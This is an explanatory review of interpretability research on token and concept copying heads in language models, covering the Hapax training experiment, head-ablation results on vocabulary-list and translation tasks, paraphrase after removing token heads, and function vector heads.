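Şahin and colleagues also tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks, in which the prompt gives five examples and the model completes a sixth. These tasks are "abstractive", meaning that the model has to produce the answer instead of picking it out of the question. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo".

A model can sometimes get the right answer by copying it from the examples. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays. The answer is always one of four instruments, so it often appears among the five examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran every task a second time with examples that never contained the correct answer.

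| Tasks | Normal model | Hapax model | Normal model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
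| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With ordinary examples, the Hapax model was about as accurate overall as the normal model (19.5% compared with 20.6%). With the answer excluded, it was more accurate (22.1% compared with 15.1%). But it did much worse on tasks whose answer is in the question. When asked to repeat the first of three words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model only 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random.

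The Hapax model's lead when the examples exclude the correct answer is partly an artifact of its tendency to avoid words that have already occurred. In a sentiment task, the normal model fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the correct label was removed from the examples, presumably because it copied a wrong one. The Hapax model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, though less helpful examples can't have made it better at judging sentiment. It improved because avoiding the labels in the examples no longer meant avoiding the correct one. Excluding the correct label therefore shifts the test's advantage from models that copy to models that avoid repetition.

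The fairest comparisons are the word tasks and translation, where excluding the answer changes almost nothing because the examples rarely contained it. The Hapax model did better on both. Most of its lead on the word tasks came from plurals and past tenses. Neither model got above 2.5% on synonyms or antonyms.

Translation accuracy was very low too, at 4.3% for the normal model and 6.1% for the Hapax model. From French the scores were 11.0% and 11.9%, and from Japanese 0.4% and 2.3%. Strict scoring probably accounts for some of this. The expected English word for French "abus" was "maltreatment", so "abuse" would have been marked wrong. Both models were also small and had little training. Concept heads should matter most for translation, synonyms and antonyms, but neither model did these tasks well enough to reveal much about those heads.

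A stricter version of Hapax also masked near repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and cut random copying by 89%. Translation accuracy rose to 7.9%, the highest of the three models, while average accuracy over all the tasks fell to 10.9%. Şahin and colleagues think translation accuracy did not fall because words in different languages rarely have token vectors similar enough to be masked.

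### Whether concept heads depend on token heads

The Hapax results are evidence that a model doesn't need a large set of strong token heads before it can develop concept heads. Concept copying scores were about the same with one strong token head as with 12. The path Feucht and colleagues observed in OLMo-2-7b therefore seems to be common but not required.

Concept heads might still depend on a brief or partial phase of token copying. The experiment did not rule this out, because the Hapax model could still copy some random sequences and had heads with moderate prefix-matching scores. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so tracing the model's top concept heads back through training could show whether they ever scored well on token copying.

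No experiment directly tests whether the Hapax model uses its concept heads. The appendix reports their scores, but its few-shot ablations cover only function vector heads, previous-token heads and heads with high prefix-matching scores. The limitations section nevertheless describes both function vector heads and concept heads as causally important under Hapax. The project page claims only that both kinds develop and that function vector heads remain causally important, which fits the experiments better. A concept copying score is causal because it measures how patching a head changes a prediction, but it doesn't show that translation or any other few-shot task depends on that head.

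The accuracy figures and the concept scores come from one pair of 1-billion-parameter models with the same random seed. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, but did not test concept copying in them. In these pairs, the normal models had 8 and 9 heads that passed 80% prefix matching, while the Hapax models had 1 and 2. Both kinds of model learned the abstractive tasks at about the same time.

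Accuracy results were similar for a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters each. The Hapax model averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the normal model 23.0%. On translation, they scored 13.3% and 9.6% respectively, which is still low but high enough that a drop from removing the top concept heads would be visible.

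## Removing each kind of head: copying, translation and synonyms

Feucht and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads of each kind and measured which tasks the model then did worse on. If the two routes can work separately, the model should still be able to translate without its token heads and copy nonsense without its concept heads.

### The vocabulary-list task

The tasks all use the same layout of two numbered lists, so that they differ as little as possible except in whether meaning matters.

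1. Write a numbered list of ten items, such as ten French words.
2. Below it, begin a second list with the answers in the same order, here the English translations. Fill in answers 1 to 9 and stop after "10."
3. Let the model predict the next token. The prediction is correct if it is the first token of the tenth answer.
4. Do this for 1,024 prompts per task to get the intact model's accuracy.
5. Take the top k heads from one of the two rankings, replace their outputs at every position with their averages over random Pile documents, and measure the accuracy again. Repeat for larger values of k, and then for the other ranking.

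A French-English prompt looks like this, with the middle items left out:

```
French vocab:
1. completement
2. inconstitutionnalité
...
9. condensateur
10. saumons
English translation:
1. completely
2. unconstitutionality
...
9. capacitor
10.
```

The model should continue with "salmon". The nine finished pairs demonstrate the task, and the number 10 identifies the word to translate. The head has to match the number as well as the full stop, because every item number ends in a full stop and a head that matched only that last token could match any item in the list.

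In the nonsense task, the items consist of random tokens and the second list repeats the first:

```
Vocab:
1. any insp
2. comes look
...
9. object currently
10. ercase
Vocab:
1. any insp
2. comes look
...
9. object currently
10.
```

The answer is "ercase". A few of the random items in this prompt, such as "fix" and "there", are real words, so a model that could copy only meanings might still get some prompts right.

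The translation pairs cover five languages. Other tasks ask for a synonym, an antonym, the same English word in capitals or title case, or the same English word unchanged. Feucht and colleagues left out pairs whose words begin with the same token, except in the two exact-copying tasks. Without this filter, a model that copied the French word "table" would get credit for translating it into English.

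The token copying score measured how much a head helps to copy random tokens, so it would be surprising if the model could still copy nonsense without the top token heads. The other tasks it can still do without them are more informative. The concept heads were ranked using names in random text, so worse translation after removing them is a new finding about these heads.

### Results in Llama-2-7b

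| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | survives |
| Translating into English | survives | fails |
| Synonyms | survive, from a low start | fail |
| Antonyms | survive | fail |
| Capitals and title case | survive | survive |
| Copying English words | survives | survives |

"Fails" and "survives" summarize curves that Feucht and colleagues plotted of each task's accuracy, as a percentage of the intact model's, against the number of heads removed. They found that as more token heads are removed, accuracy falls much faster on nonsense copying than on tasks that depend on meaning. The gap between translation and nonsense copying is widest when about 80 concept heads are removed. That is nearly 8% of the model's heads, so the meaning route, as this experiment defines it, is a fairly large group.

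The model can still copy English words when either set of heads is removed, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to the two routes working in parallel. It can copy "recover" by its first token or by its meaning. The model can also still capitalize words after either removal, since it can start from a word's spelling or its meaning and then change the case.

Another possible explanation for English copying is that it is so easy that heads outside both lists can do it. Removing both sets of heads at once would test this directly, because the two-route explanation predicts that English copying would then fail.

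The test is also easy because the prompt provides nine finished answers and the model has to add only one more. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and had each model write out an English list starting from its first item, only Llama-3-8b reproduced the list.

### What two opposite patterns show

Neuropsychologists call this result a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first task but spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. The two findings together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

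If Feucht and colleagues had removed only the token heads, nonsense copying would have failed and translation would have survived. That result would not have established that there are two mechanisms, because a single mechanism could produce it if nonsense copying needed more of that mechanism's capacity. For example, if nonsense copying needs 90% of the capacity and translation needs 60%, destroying a quarter of it leaves 75%, which is enough only for translation.

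Removing the concept heads in Llama-2-7b impaired translation but spared nonsense copying. This couldn't happen if the two tasks were just a harder and an easier use of the same capacity, because any damage that left enough for nonsense copying, the harder task, would also leave enough for translation.

Psychologists make the same argument about reading. G.R.'s errors alone could mean that some kinds of reading are more fragile than others, but that makes it much harder to explain surface dyslexia, which causes nearly opposite errors.

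The argument also doesn't require the tasks to be equally hard. A loss of 20 percentage points may not mean the same thing for translation as for nonsense copying, but the comparison can stay within each task. Removing the concept heads hurts translation more than removing the token heads does, and the reverse is true for nonsense copying.

A double dissociation could appear even if the model doesn't have two separate systems. Heads could lie on a continuum, with some specialized in spelling, some in meaning and many doing a little of both. The two rankings would then select heads from opposite ends, and removing each group in turn would produce the same double dissociation. Heads 11.2 and 13.23 in Llama-2-7b, which attend both to next tokens and to the ends of words, make this a realistic possibility.

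It also leaves open why translation fails. The natural explanation is that the meaning of "saumons" no longer reaches the final position. However, the top concept head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, is also its top function vector head, and removing function vector heads damages translation too, so the model may still have the word's meaning but lack the information that the task is to translate it. The scoring can't separate these cases because it counts any wrong token as an error, whether the model copies the French word or translates the wrong item. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help distinguish them.

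### Exceptions in the other three models

In all four models, removing concept heads harms tasks that depend on meaning much more than tasks that don't, though the other details vary by model.

Llama-3-8b behaves much like Llama-2-7b except on capitalization, which seems to use both kinds of heads. A word in capitals usually splits into different tokens from the same word in lowercase, so copying the original tokens isn't enough. The model needs some information about the word's spelling, which it could get partly through each route.

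In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying, though English copying stays high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept and token heads may overlap more in this model than in the Llama models. The short lists of top heads do overlap more, which supports this. Removing only the concept heads that rank low on token copying would be a simple test. The double dissociation still holds in a weaker form, because removing the token heads leaves the meaning tasks largely intact.

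Pythia-6.9b is a more serious exception. Removing its token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. The argument for separate routes relies on two opposite patterns, so it doesn't work for this model, where only one is clearly present. Its heads might all contribute to one general copying ability, and translation might need more of it than nonsense copying does.

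Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's short training left the two routes partly fused, but they have no other good explanation for the Pythia result. If the routes were fused, removing the token heads should damage both routes and leave Pythia no way to copy English words, yet its English copying and capitalization stay fairly high. Perhaps the damage to each route is partial and English copying is easy enough to survive it.

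Researchers could test the training explanation by repeating the removals on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7b that had seen about as much text as Pythia. If token heads matter for translation in that checkpoint but not in the finished model, too little training is a good explanation. If they don't matter in the early checkpoint either, the cause is probably something else about Pythia.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2025) found that induction heads also matter for other tasks. Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Accuracy on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of seeing examples in the prompt.

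This seems to conflict with the survival of translation in the same Llama model, but literal copying may be more useful in some tasks than in others. Many standard language tasks have only a few possible labels, which recur in the examples, so a model can gain accuracy by copying one. The normally trained model in the Hapax experiment seems to have done this on sentiment. In a vocabulary list, the nine finished translations rarely contain the tenth answer, so copying them helps little. The two experiments may also have removed different heads.

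### Words of one, two and three tokens

The main comparison confounds meaning with length in tokens. Translation involves meaning, but also long words such as "inconstitutionnalité", which takes many tokens, whereas "ercase" takes one. Concept heads might be necessary only for items that span several tokens, whatever those items mean.

Feucht and colleagues checked this in Llama-2-7b by grouping words by their number of tokens and repeating the removals on some of the tasks. Translation and exact copying were clearly separated for words of two and three tokens. For single-token words, removing the concept heads harmed translation less, but the separation remained.

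Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, which in this case is also the word's last token, where its meaning is available. They may therefore copy some of that meaning.

In the single-token case, both kinds of heads can read from the same position, so a difference in where they read is unlikely to account for the remaining separation. They probably also differ in what they extract from that position.

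This control used 256 prompts per task instead of 1,024, so its standard errors are about twice as large (about 3 percentage points at 50% accuracy, compared with 1.6 in the main experiment). Feucht and colleagues ran it only on Llama-2-7b, so it can't show whether word length explains any of the exceptions in the other models.

### Choices that can change the result

Feucht and colleagues removed each head at every position in the prompt. When Şahin and colleagues tested individual heads on repeated random sequences in the Hapax experiment, they removed them only at the last position, because an induction head at the end of the text depends on previous-token heads that acted earlier. Removing a previous-token head everywhere would stop the copying, and an experimenter might then mistake it for an induction head. In their normally trained model, removing just two previous-token heads brought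 accuracy close to zero.

Feucht and colleagues had already chosen their heads by patching at a single position, so they were unlikely to make that mistake. But a head that copies at the final position may do something else at earlier positions. If some concept heads help to assemble "saumons" at its last token, removing them at every position would stop the model from representing the French word properly, and translation would fail before there was anything to copy.

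Removing heads only at the last position would avoid this problem, but the model could fetch the word at "10" and pass it on to the full stop through a different head. The removal would then miss the head that fetched the word. Running the experiment both ways would show how much of the damage comes from the final lookup. Nonsense copying survives the removal of the concept heads, so the model probably doesn't need them to keep track of places in the list.

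Mean ablation replaced each removed head's output with an average over ordinary documents, few of which look like numbered vocabulary lists. If a head produces a particular output throughout any list, ablation removes that output too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* avoids this problem by averaging over the same kind of text it tests on. The mismatch could exaggerate the damage in the vocabulary-list experiment, but it probably doesn't explain the opposite patterns, since every task has the same layout.

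Removing any 80 heads might harm a model. The two rankings partly control for this, because removing heads from either one leaves some tasks intact. But concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, so removing 80 of them takes many heads from those layers, and translation may depend on those layers for reasons unrelated to copying words. The best control would be to remove random heads, matching the number of concept heads removed from each layer.

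Removing random heads as a control can have very different effects in different models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing 30 random heads, matched by layer, reduced GPT-2 small's copying ability by a median of only 1.9%. In the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M, removing 32 random heads from outside the induction group reduced it by 63.5%. Removing almost any large set of heads stops GPT-Neo from copying, so a drop after removing its induction heads is only weak evidence that copying depends on those heads in particular.

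Llama-2-7b was poor at synonyms even before Feucht and colleagues removed any heads, and they plotted all results relative to starting accuracy, which makes small changes look large. A model that starts at 10% gets about 102 of 1,024 prompts right, and chance typically changes that number by about 10, or nearly a tenth of the starting accuracy. For a task that starts at 90%, the same variation is only about 1% of the starting accuracy.

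The answer keys probably keep some of these accuracies low. One antonym prompt gives "amphibious" as the opposite of "underwater" and "cut" as the opposite of "enlarge". In the French prompt above, the answer for "vaccinés" is "inoculated", so a model that wrote "vaccinated" for such an item would be marked wrong. The translation and antonym results are easier to trust than the synonym result, which agrees with them but would be weak evidence on its own.

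### Backup heads

If a model can still do a task after some heads are removed, other heads may be compensating. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removes heads in groups and shows how large this effect can be for token copying.

The experiment used a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Its measure of copying is the induction gain, the average loss on the first sequence minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, the loss was 12.61 on the first sequence and 0.21 on the copy, for a gain of 12.40. The group contained 30 of the model's 144 heads, including the five known induction heads. Removing different parts of the group gave these results:

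| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| The rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the rest | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

If the heads worked independently, removing the previous-token head and the other 24 together would reduce the gain by about 15%. Removing them actually reduces it by 72.9%, even though all five induction heads are still in place. Apparently, the previous-token head can compensate for the loss of the other 24, and they can compensate for the loss of it.

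GPT-2-medium is a more extreme case. Removing its five strongest induction heads raised the loss on the copy from 0.20 to 0.62, which destroyed only 4.7% of the gain. Removing the whole group of 47 heads destroyed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random heads. From the first result alone, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that induction heads hardly matter for induction.

In Pythia-2.8B, a smaller relative of the Pythia model whose routes looked fused, the five heads accounted for 41.3% of the gain and the whole group for 97.1%. But that group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is hardly a specific mechanism. Removing the same number of heads from outside the group reduced the gain by only 2.9%, so the number of heads alone does not explain the loss.

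In the vocabulary-list experiment, translation collapses without the concept heads, so neither backup heads nor any other part of the model can be replacing them. The tasks that still work after a removal are less conclusive. The model can translate without the token heads, but when intact it might still use them for part of the work. The same is true of copying nonsense without the concept heads.

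Removing heads in order of their scores catches some backup heads, because lower-scoring heads are included once k is large enough. It misses backup heads that score zero because they act only when others fail. To find these, researchers could remove the top concept heads first and then score the remaining heads again on the damaged model.

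## Paraphrase when the token heads are removed

The vocabulary-list task tests one word at a time, and all wrong answers score the same. Feucht and colleagues also had the models copy whole passages, to see what a model writes when it can't copy exactly. With their top token heads removed, the models often kept part of a sentence's meaning but changed its wording.

### The copying test

1. Write a passage out twice, to encourage the model to repeat it, and add the first token of a third copy.
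2. Let the intact model continue.
3. Mean-ablate the 32 heads with the highest token copying scores, at every position, and let the model continue from the same prompt.

Each of the four models has 1,024 heads, so removing 32 takes out about 3% of them. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 for its effect, calling it a "sweet spot" because it changes the wording without making the model stop copying altogether.

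### One sentence in three models

The sentence comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. In it, the narrator, who is writing a commentary on another man's poem, says he has reread his comments "not without pleasure" and has often caught himself borrowing from the poet. The intact models repeated the sentence word for word, while the ablated models changed its phrases as follows.

| Original phrase | Llama-2-7b, 32 heads removed | OLMo-2-7b, 32 removed | Pythia-6.9b, 32 removed | Pythia-6.9b, 16 removed |
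|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not without pleasure" | missing | "I have not found them without pleasure" | missing | kept |
| "my comments to his lines" | "my comments on his lines" | "his lines again" | "my comments on his lines" | kept |
| "in many cases" | "many times" | kept | missing | moved |
| "a kind of opalescent light" | moved to the end | kept | missing | kept |
| "my poet's fiery orb" | "his fiery orb" | "his fiery orb" | missing | kept |
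| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The overlap is twice the number of words that the original and the new version share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both.

Llama-2-7b comes closest to a true paraphrase. Its sentence omits the narrator's pleasure but otherwise means much the same as the original. Only two of its 25 words, "on" and "times", don't occur in the original. OLMo-2-7b keeps slightly more of the wording but changes the meaning more, because its narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3-8b also paraphrased.

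Pythia-6.9b kept the opening but then departed from the original. Its narrator finds his comments "in general, true" and agrees with them, with no mention of the borrowed light. With only 16 heads removed, the model used every word of the original and only moved "in many cases". However, Feucht and colleagues also gave it more of the sentence's opening in that run, which may partly explain the closer copy.

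Llama-2-7b and OLMo-2-7b both wrote "opalescent", a word they would be very unlikely to produce without copying. Removing 32 heads leaves many weaker token heads in place, and these may have copied the word exactly. The concept heads may instead have carried its meaning, which later layers turned back into the word, but if only the meaning had been copied, one might expect a near-synonym such as "iridescent" at least sometimes.

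### A Python loop

Feucht and colleagues ran the same test on a short piece of code, which puts every second item of the list `bar` into a new list called `foo`:

```
foo = []
for i in range(len(bar)):
    if i % 2 == 0:
        foo.append(bar[i])
```

Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote a list comprehension, Python's compact notation for building a list:

```
foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar)) if i % 2 == 0]
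```

Both versions produce the same list. This is the clearest example of the form changing while the meaning stays the same, because anyone can check it by running the code.

The other three models didn't do this. Llama-2-7b also wrote a comprehension, but its code treats `bar` as a list of lists and tests a variable `i` that the line never defines. OLMo-2-7b repeated the loop without the line that creates the empty list. Pythia-6.9b wrote `foo = foo.append(foo)`, which adds the list to itself and then sets `foo` to `None`, Python's empty value.

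Concept heads can explain only part of what Llama-3-8b did. They copy the meaning of a word or name, but no single word carries the meaning of the whole loop. The model presumably also relied on what it had learned in training about loops and comprehensions, which programmers often use interchangeably.

### Word lists

The models did worse on a numbered list of ten unrelated English words. Llama-3-8b copied all ten words and left out only the numbers, but OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words. OLMo-2-7b wrote headings such as "English to French" and "German to Russian", and Pythia-6.9b repeated "English-French dictionary" line after line.

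Llama-2-7b turned the list into sentences in the same order, with "hospital" in the first sentence, "unlucky" in the third, and so on up to the ninth word, "cortical". For the second word, "visage", the model wrote "Her face was covered in bandages."

A list of unrelated words may be harder to copy than a sentence because grammar and topic limit what can come next in a sentence, while nothing about "wizard" suggests that the next word is "unfair". A model that can't track its position in the text can use those limits to finish a sentence plausibly, but it can't finish the list.

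### The comparison with deep dyslexia

On their project page, Feucht and colleagues describe removing token heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia". Llama-2-7b's substitution of "face" for "visage" is the same kind of error as the patient G.R. reading CANARY as "parrot". Its substitution of "times" for "cases" is nearly the same kind.

Such substitutions are rare in the published outputs, though. Feucht and colleagues note that much of the rewording is of phrases. The models drop, move or recast phrases and leave most of the content words unchanged, whereas G.R. replaced the words themselves when reading single words. The word list is the closest match to his test, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b produced no related words on it.

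The tasks also differ. G.R. could copy newspaper paragraphs correctly and made his errors when reading aloud, while the ablated models fail at copying. The comparison works only if a model's copying corresponds to a person's reading aloud.

Similar comparisons between damaged models and patients have not held up well in detail. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of the weights in five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They scored the models' output for symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, and compared it with 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Some kinds of damage resembled some human types of aphasia more than others, but the mix of symptoms and their overall frequency were very different. Roll and colleagues damaged whole weight matrices rather than selected heads,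 so their result doesn't directly contradict the deep dyslexia comparison, but it does make a resemblance based on a few errors less convincing.

Errors of meaning don't require two routes either. Roll and colleagues recount that Hinton and Shallice reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia in a small neural network in 1991. Two years later, Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage can cause opposite impairments in a network without separate modules.

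### How far the examples go

Feucht and colleagues published outputs for one sentence, one loop and one word list. They don't report how often the ablated models paraphrase, or how many passages they tried. They used default sampling settings, so another run might give different text. They released a notebook for generating more examples.

Slight damage to exact copying could produce a paraphrase. Suppose removing the token heads lowered the probability of each correct token to 95%, and the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities. It would copy a 35-token sentence exactly only about one time in six, since $0.95^{35} \approx 0.17$. After an error, the model has to continue from its own wording. Once Llama-2-7b had written "borrowing from his fiery orb", it could only mention the opalescent light afterwards. A reworded sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost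 most of its ability to copy exactly.

The examples also don't establish that the concept heads supply the meaning. Perhaps any model with weakened copying falls back on ordinary prediction, which would produce similar text when the context contains two copies of the sentence. If the concept heads do carry the meaning, removing them as well should make the paraphrases lose it. Feucht and colleagues did not report this test.

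### Measuring paraphrase

A proper test would use several hundred passages and record whether each output matches the original exactly and how similar it is in meaning. An output would count as a paraphrase if it means the same as the original but doesn't match it exactly. Overlap in wording can't replace a measure of meaning, since OLMo-2-7b's version of the Nabokov sentence shares more wording with the original than Llama-2-7b's does but changes the meaning more.

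A test should vary the number of removed heads from zero to well past 32. If removing token heads causes paraphrase, exact matches should drop early while similarity of meaning stays high over a range of head counts. If both fall together, the published examples probably come from a narrow range between copying and breakdown.

The comparison has to include the intact model's rate of exact copying, because ordinary models also make copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), a method for reproducing passages exactly raised Qwen3-8B's rate of exact matches by an average of 13 percentage points across nine unfamiliar prompt formats.

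The test also needs a control that removes the same number of random heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing against both random heads and heads from the same layers, on examples that were not used to choose the heads. Random heads can include some that copy, so *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random selection.

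*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) used most of this design for a different task, in which models must find information that a passage expresses in other words. It removed increasing numbers of top-ranked heads and scored 800 answers by their overlap with the correct ones. In most models, removing the top 50 heads brought the score close to zero, while removing random heads left it near its starting level.

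No published study appears to have run such a test for paraphrase after removing token heads, but some have measured related effects. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) silenced the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model and let it generate text freely. In two comparisons, its accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66% to 26% and from 81% to 56%. Its accuracy on new combinations rose from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%, so weaker copying did little to help the model produce correct answers of its own.

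*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) measured meaning inside the model instead of in its output. Removing heads associated with repetition lowered accuracy, but it disturbed the model's representation of concepts less than removing random heads did. This is consistent with the idea that a model can preserve meaning even when it copies less accurately.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest result in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that name a person and then ask for the name, using 100 names and five prompt templates. The model always chose the most likely next token. They then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the position that produces the answer attend to it.

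Almost half the time, the model now referred to the right person using different tokens, for example as "George" when the prompt said "Orwell". In two of the templates, it often gave a wrong name or no name. In those templates, attention from the answer position to the name had also dropped sharply, and when He and colleagues restored it, nearly all the outputs referred to the right person again.

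Some of the inexact answers are only mild changes, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". "George" is a reasonable answer to a question about a friend's name, whereas there is little reason to reword a sentence that has just appeared twice. Still, He and colleagues counted how often the answer identifies the right person without using the exact form of the name, and they found this effect in a newer model than the four that Feucht and colleagues studied. Because they cut attention to the name and left the heads in place, their experiment can't show whether token induction heads are responsible for the exact form.

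## What concept heads and function vector heads each contribute to translation

If concept heads carry the meaning of a word, moving their outputs from one translation prompt into another should change which word the model translates but not the language it translates into. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They based their experiment on one in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which did something similar with whole hidden states.

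### Moving whole hidden states

Each prompt shows five finished word pairs and then a word to translate:

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
...
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The model should continue with "nuage". Dumas and colleagues first took two such prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other "lemon" from French to Chinese. They saved the hidden state of the German-Italian prompt's last token at one layer, then substituted it for the hidden state of the French-Chinese prompt's last token at the same layer. Llama-2-7b's output depended on which layer they used.

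| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the hidden state at the last token already specifies the output language, but the model has not yet retrieved the word to translate. Patching in this state from a prompt with Italian output makes the model retrieve "lemon" from the French-Chinese prompt and write it in Italian. A few layers later, the hidden state also contains the word, so the patch replaces both the word and the language.

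Patching this way did not produce "book" in Chinese at any layer. To get that output, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the French word, at a chosen layer and all later ones. The end of the prompt still specified Chinese, but the model now retrieved "book" from the French word's position. This worked when the patch started at layer 15 or earlier.

### Transplanting the concept heads

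Feucht and colleagues returned to the last token of the prompt, but moved only the outputs of the concept heads.

1. Give the model a Spanish-Italian prompt that ends with "niño" ("child") and an open quotation mark for the Italian word.
2. Save the outputs of the top k concept heads at the last token.
3. Run the model on a Japanese-Chinese prompt with a different word. At its last token, replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
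4. Let the model write ten tokens, and repeat the replacement at each new token.
5. Check whether the output is the Chinese word for "child".

Suppose the Japanese word means "lemon". The output then shows what the heads carried:

| | Written in Chinese | Written in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| "lemon" | 柠檬: the transplant changed nothing | limone: it changed the language |
| "child" | 孩子: it changed the meaning | bambino: it changed both |

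Patching in only the concept heads' outputs made Llama-2-7b write 孩子 ("child"). Patching the whole hidden state at this position had never transferred a new word without also transferring its output language, so the concept heads seem to carry much less information about the language than the full state.

The transplant worked best with about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's total. The gap between translation and nonsense copying in the ablation experiment was also widest at about this number. With fewer heads, the remaining ones probably still carry enough information about the original word to compete with the new one. A much larger set would include heads with unrelated functions, and replacing their outputs could disrupt how the model processes the prompt.

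The scoring was lenient. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one, and Dumas and colleagues' dataset lists several synonyms for many words. Some leniency is necessary because the ten-token outputs usually run past the end of the word. But the rule would also accept 子 alone for 孩子, or an output that gave both "lemon" and "child". This could inflate the success rate, though it wouldn't explain why the rate peaks near 80 heads.

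Feucht and colleagues found similar effects in Llama-3-8b and with two other language combinations, from Russian-Spanish into English-Japanese and from French-English into German-Russian. The transplant was least effective from French-English into German-Russian, where function vector heads had their largest effect.

### Function vector heads

A few-shot prompt has to convey both a task and a word to apply it to. In "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", the task is to give the antonym and the word is "wet". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

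They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average from the correct prompts. A head's effect on a task is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{Effect}(h,t) = P\!\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h^{\,t}\right) - P\!\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

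Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is its average for task $t$. A head's score is its effect averaged over prompts and tasks, and the heads with the highest scores are the function vector heads.

The function vector score averages a head's output over prompts with different words, which removes most of what is specific to any word and leaves what the prompts have in common, mainly the task. The concept copying score instead uses the head's output from a single prompt to test whether it carries one particular word.

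The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about a third of the way through the layers. When the prompt contained a word and no examples, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama-2-70b, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

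Feucht and colleagues then repeated their transplant with function vector heads instead of concept heads. When they transplanted from French-English translation into German-Russian translation, the model still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. When they transplanted from Spanish-Italian into Japanese-Chinese, the output did not change to Italian. Both Llama models gave these results.

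### Why the output turns English but not Italian

Concept heads seem to carry the meaning, but function vector heads seem to carry the language in only one of the two cases.

Function vector heads may carry an instruction to translate without specifying much about the target language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English prompts with French, German or Spanish answers and added them to three small models. This raised the correct translation in the model's ranking of next tokens for all ten languages tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, a vector made from one language pair raised the probability of the Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech words for "password". Seven of that model's top ten heads were the same for every translation direction.

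Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in rank is a weak measure, since a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from being the output. But if the vectors mostly mean "translate", that would explain the Italian result. The Japanese-Chinese prompt is already a translation task, so the transplant replaces one instruction to translate with another. The model can still get the output language from the label for Chinese, right before the answer.

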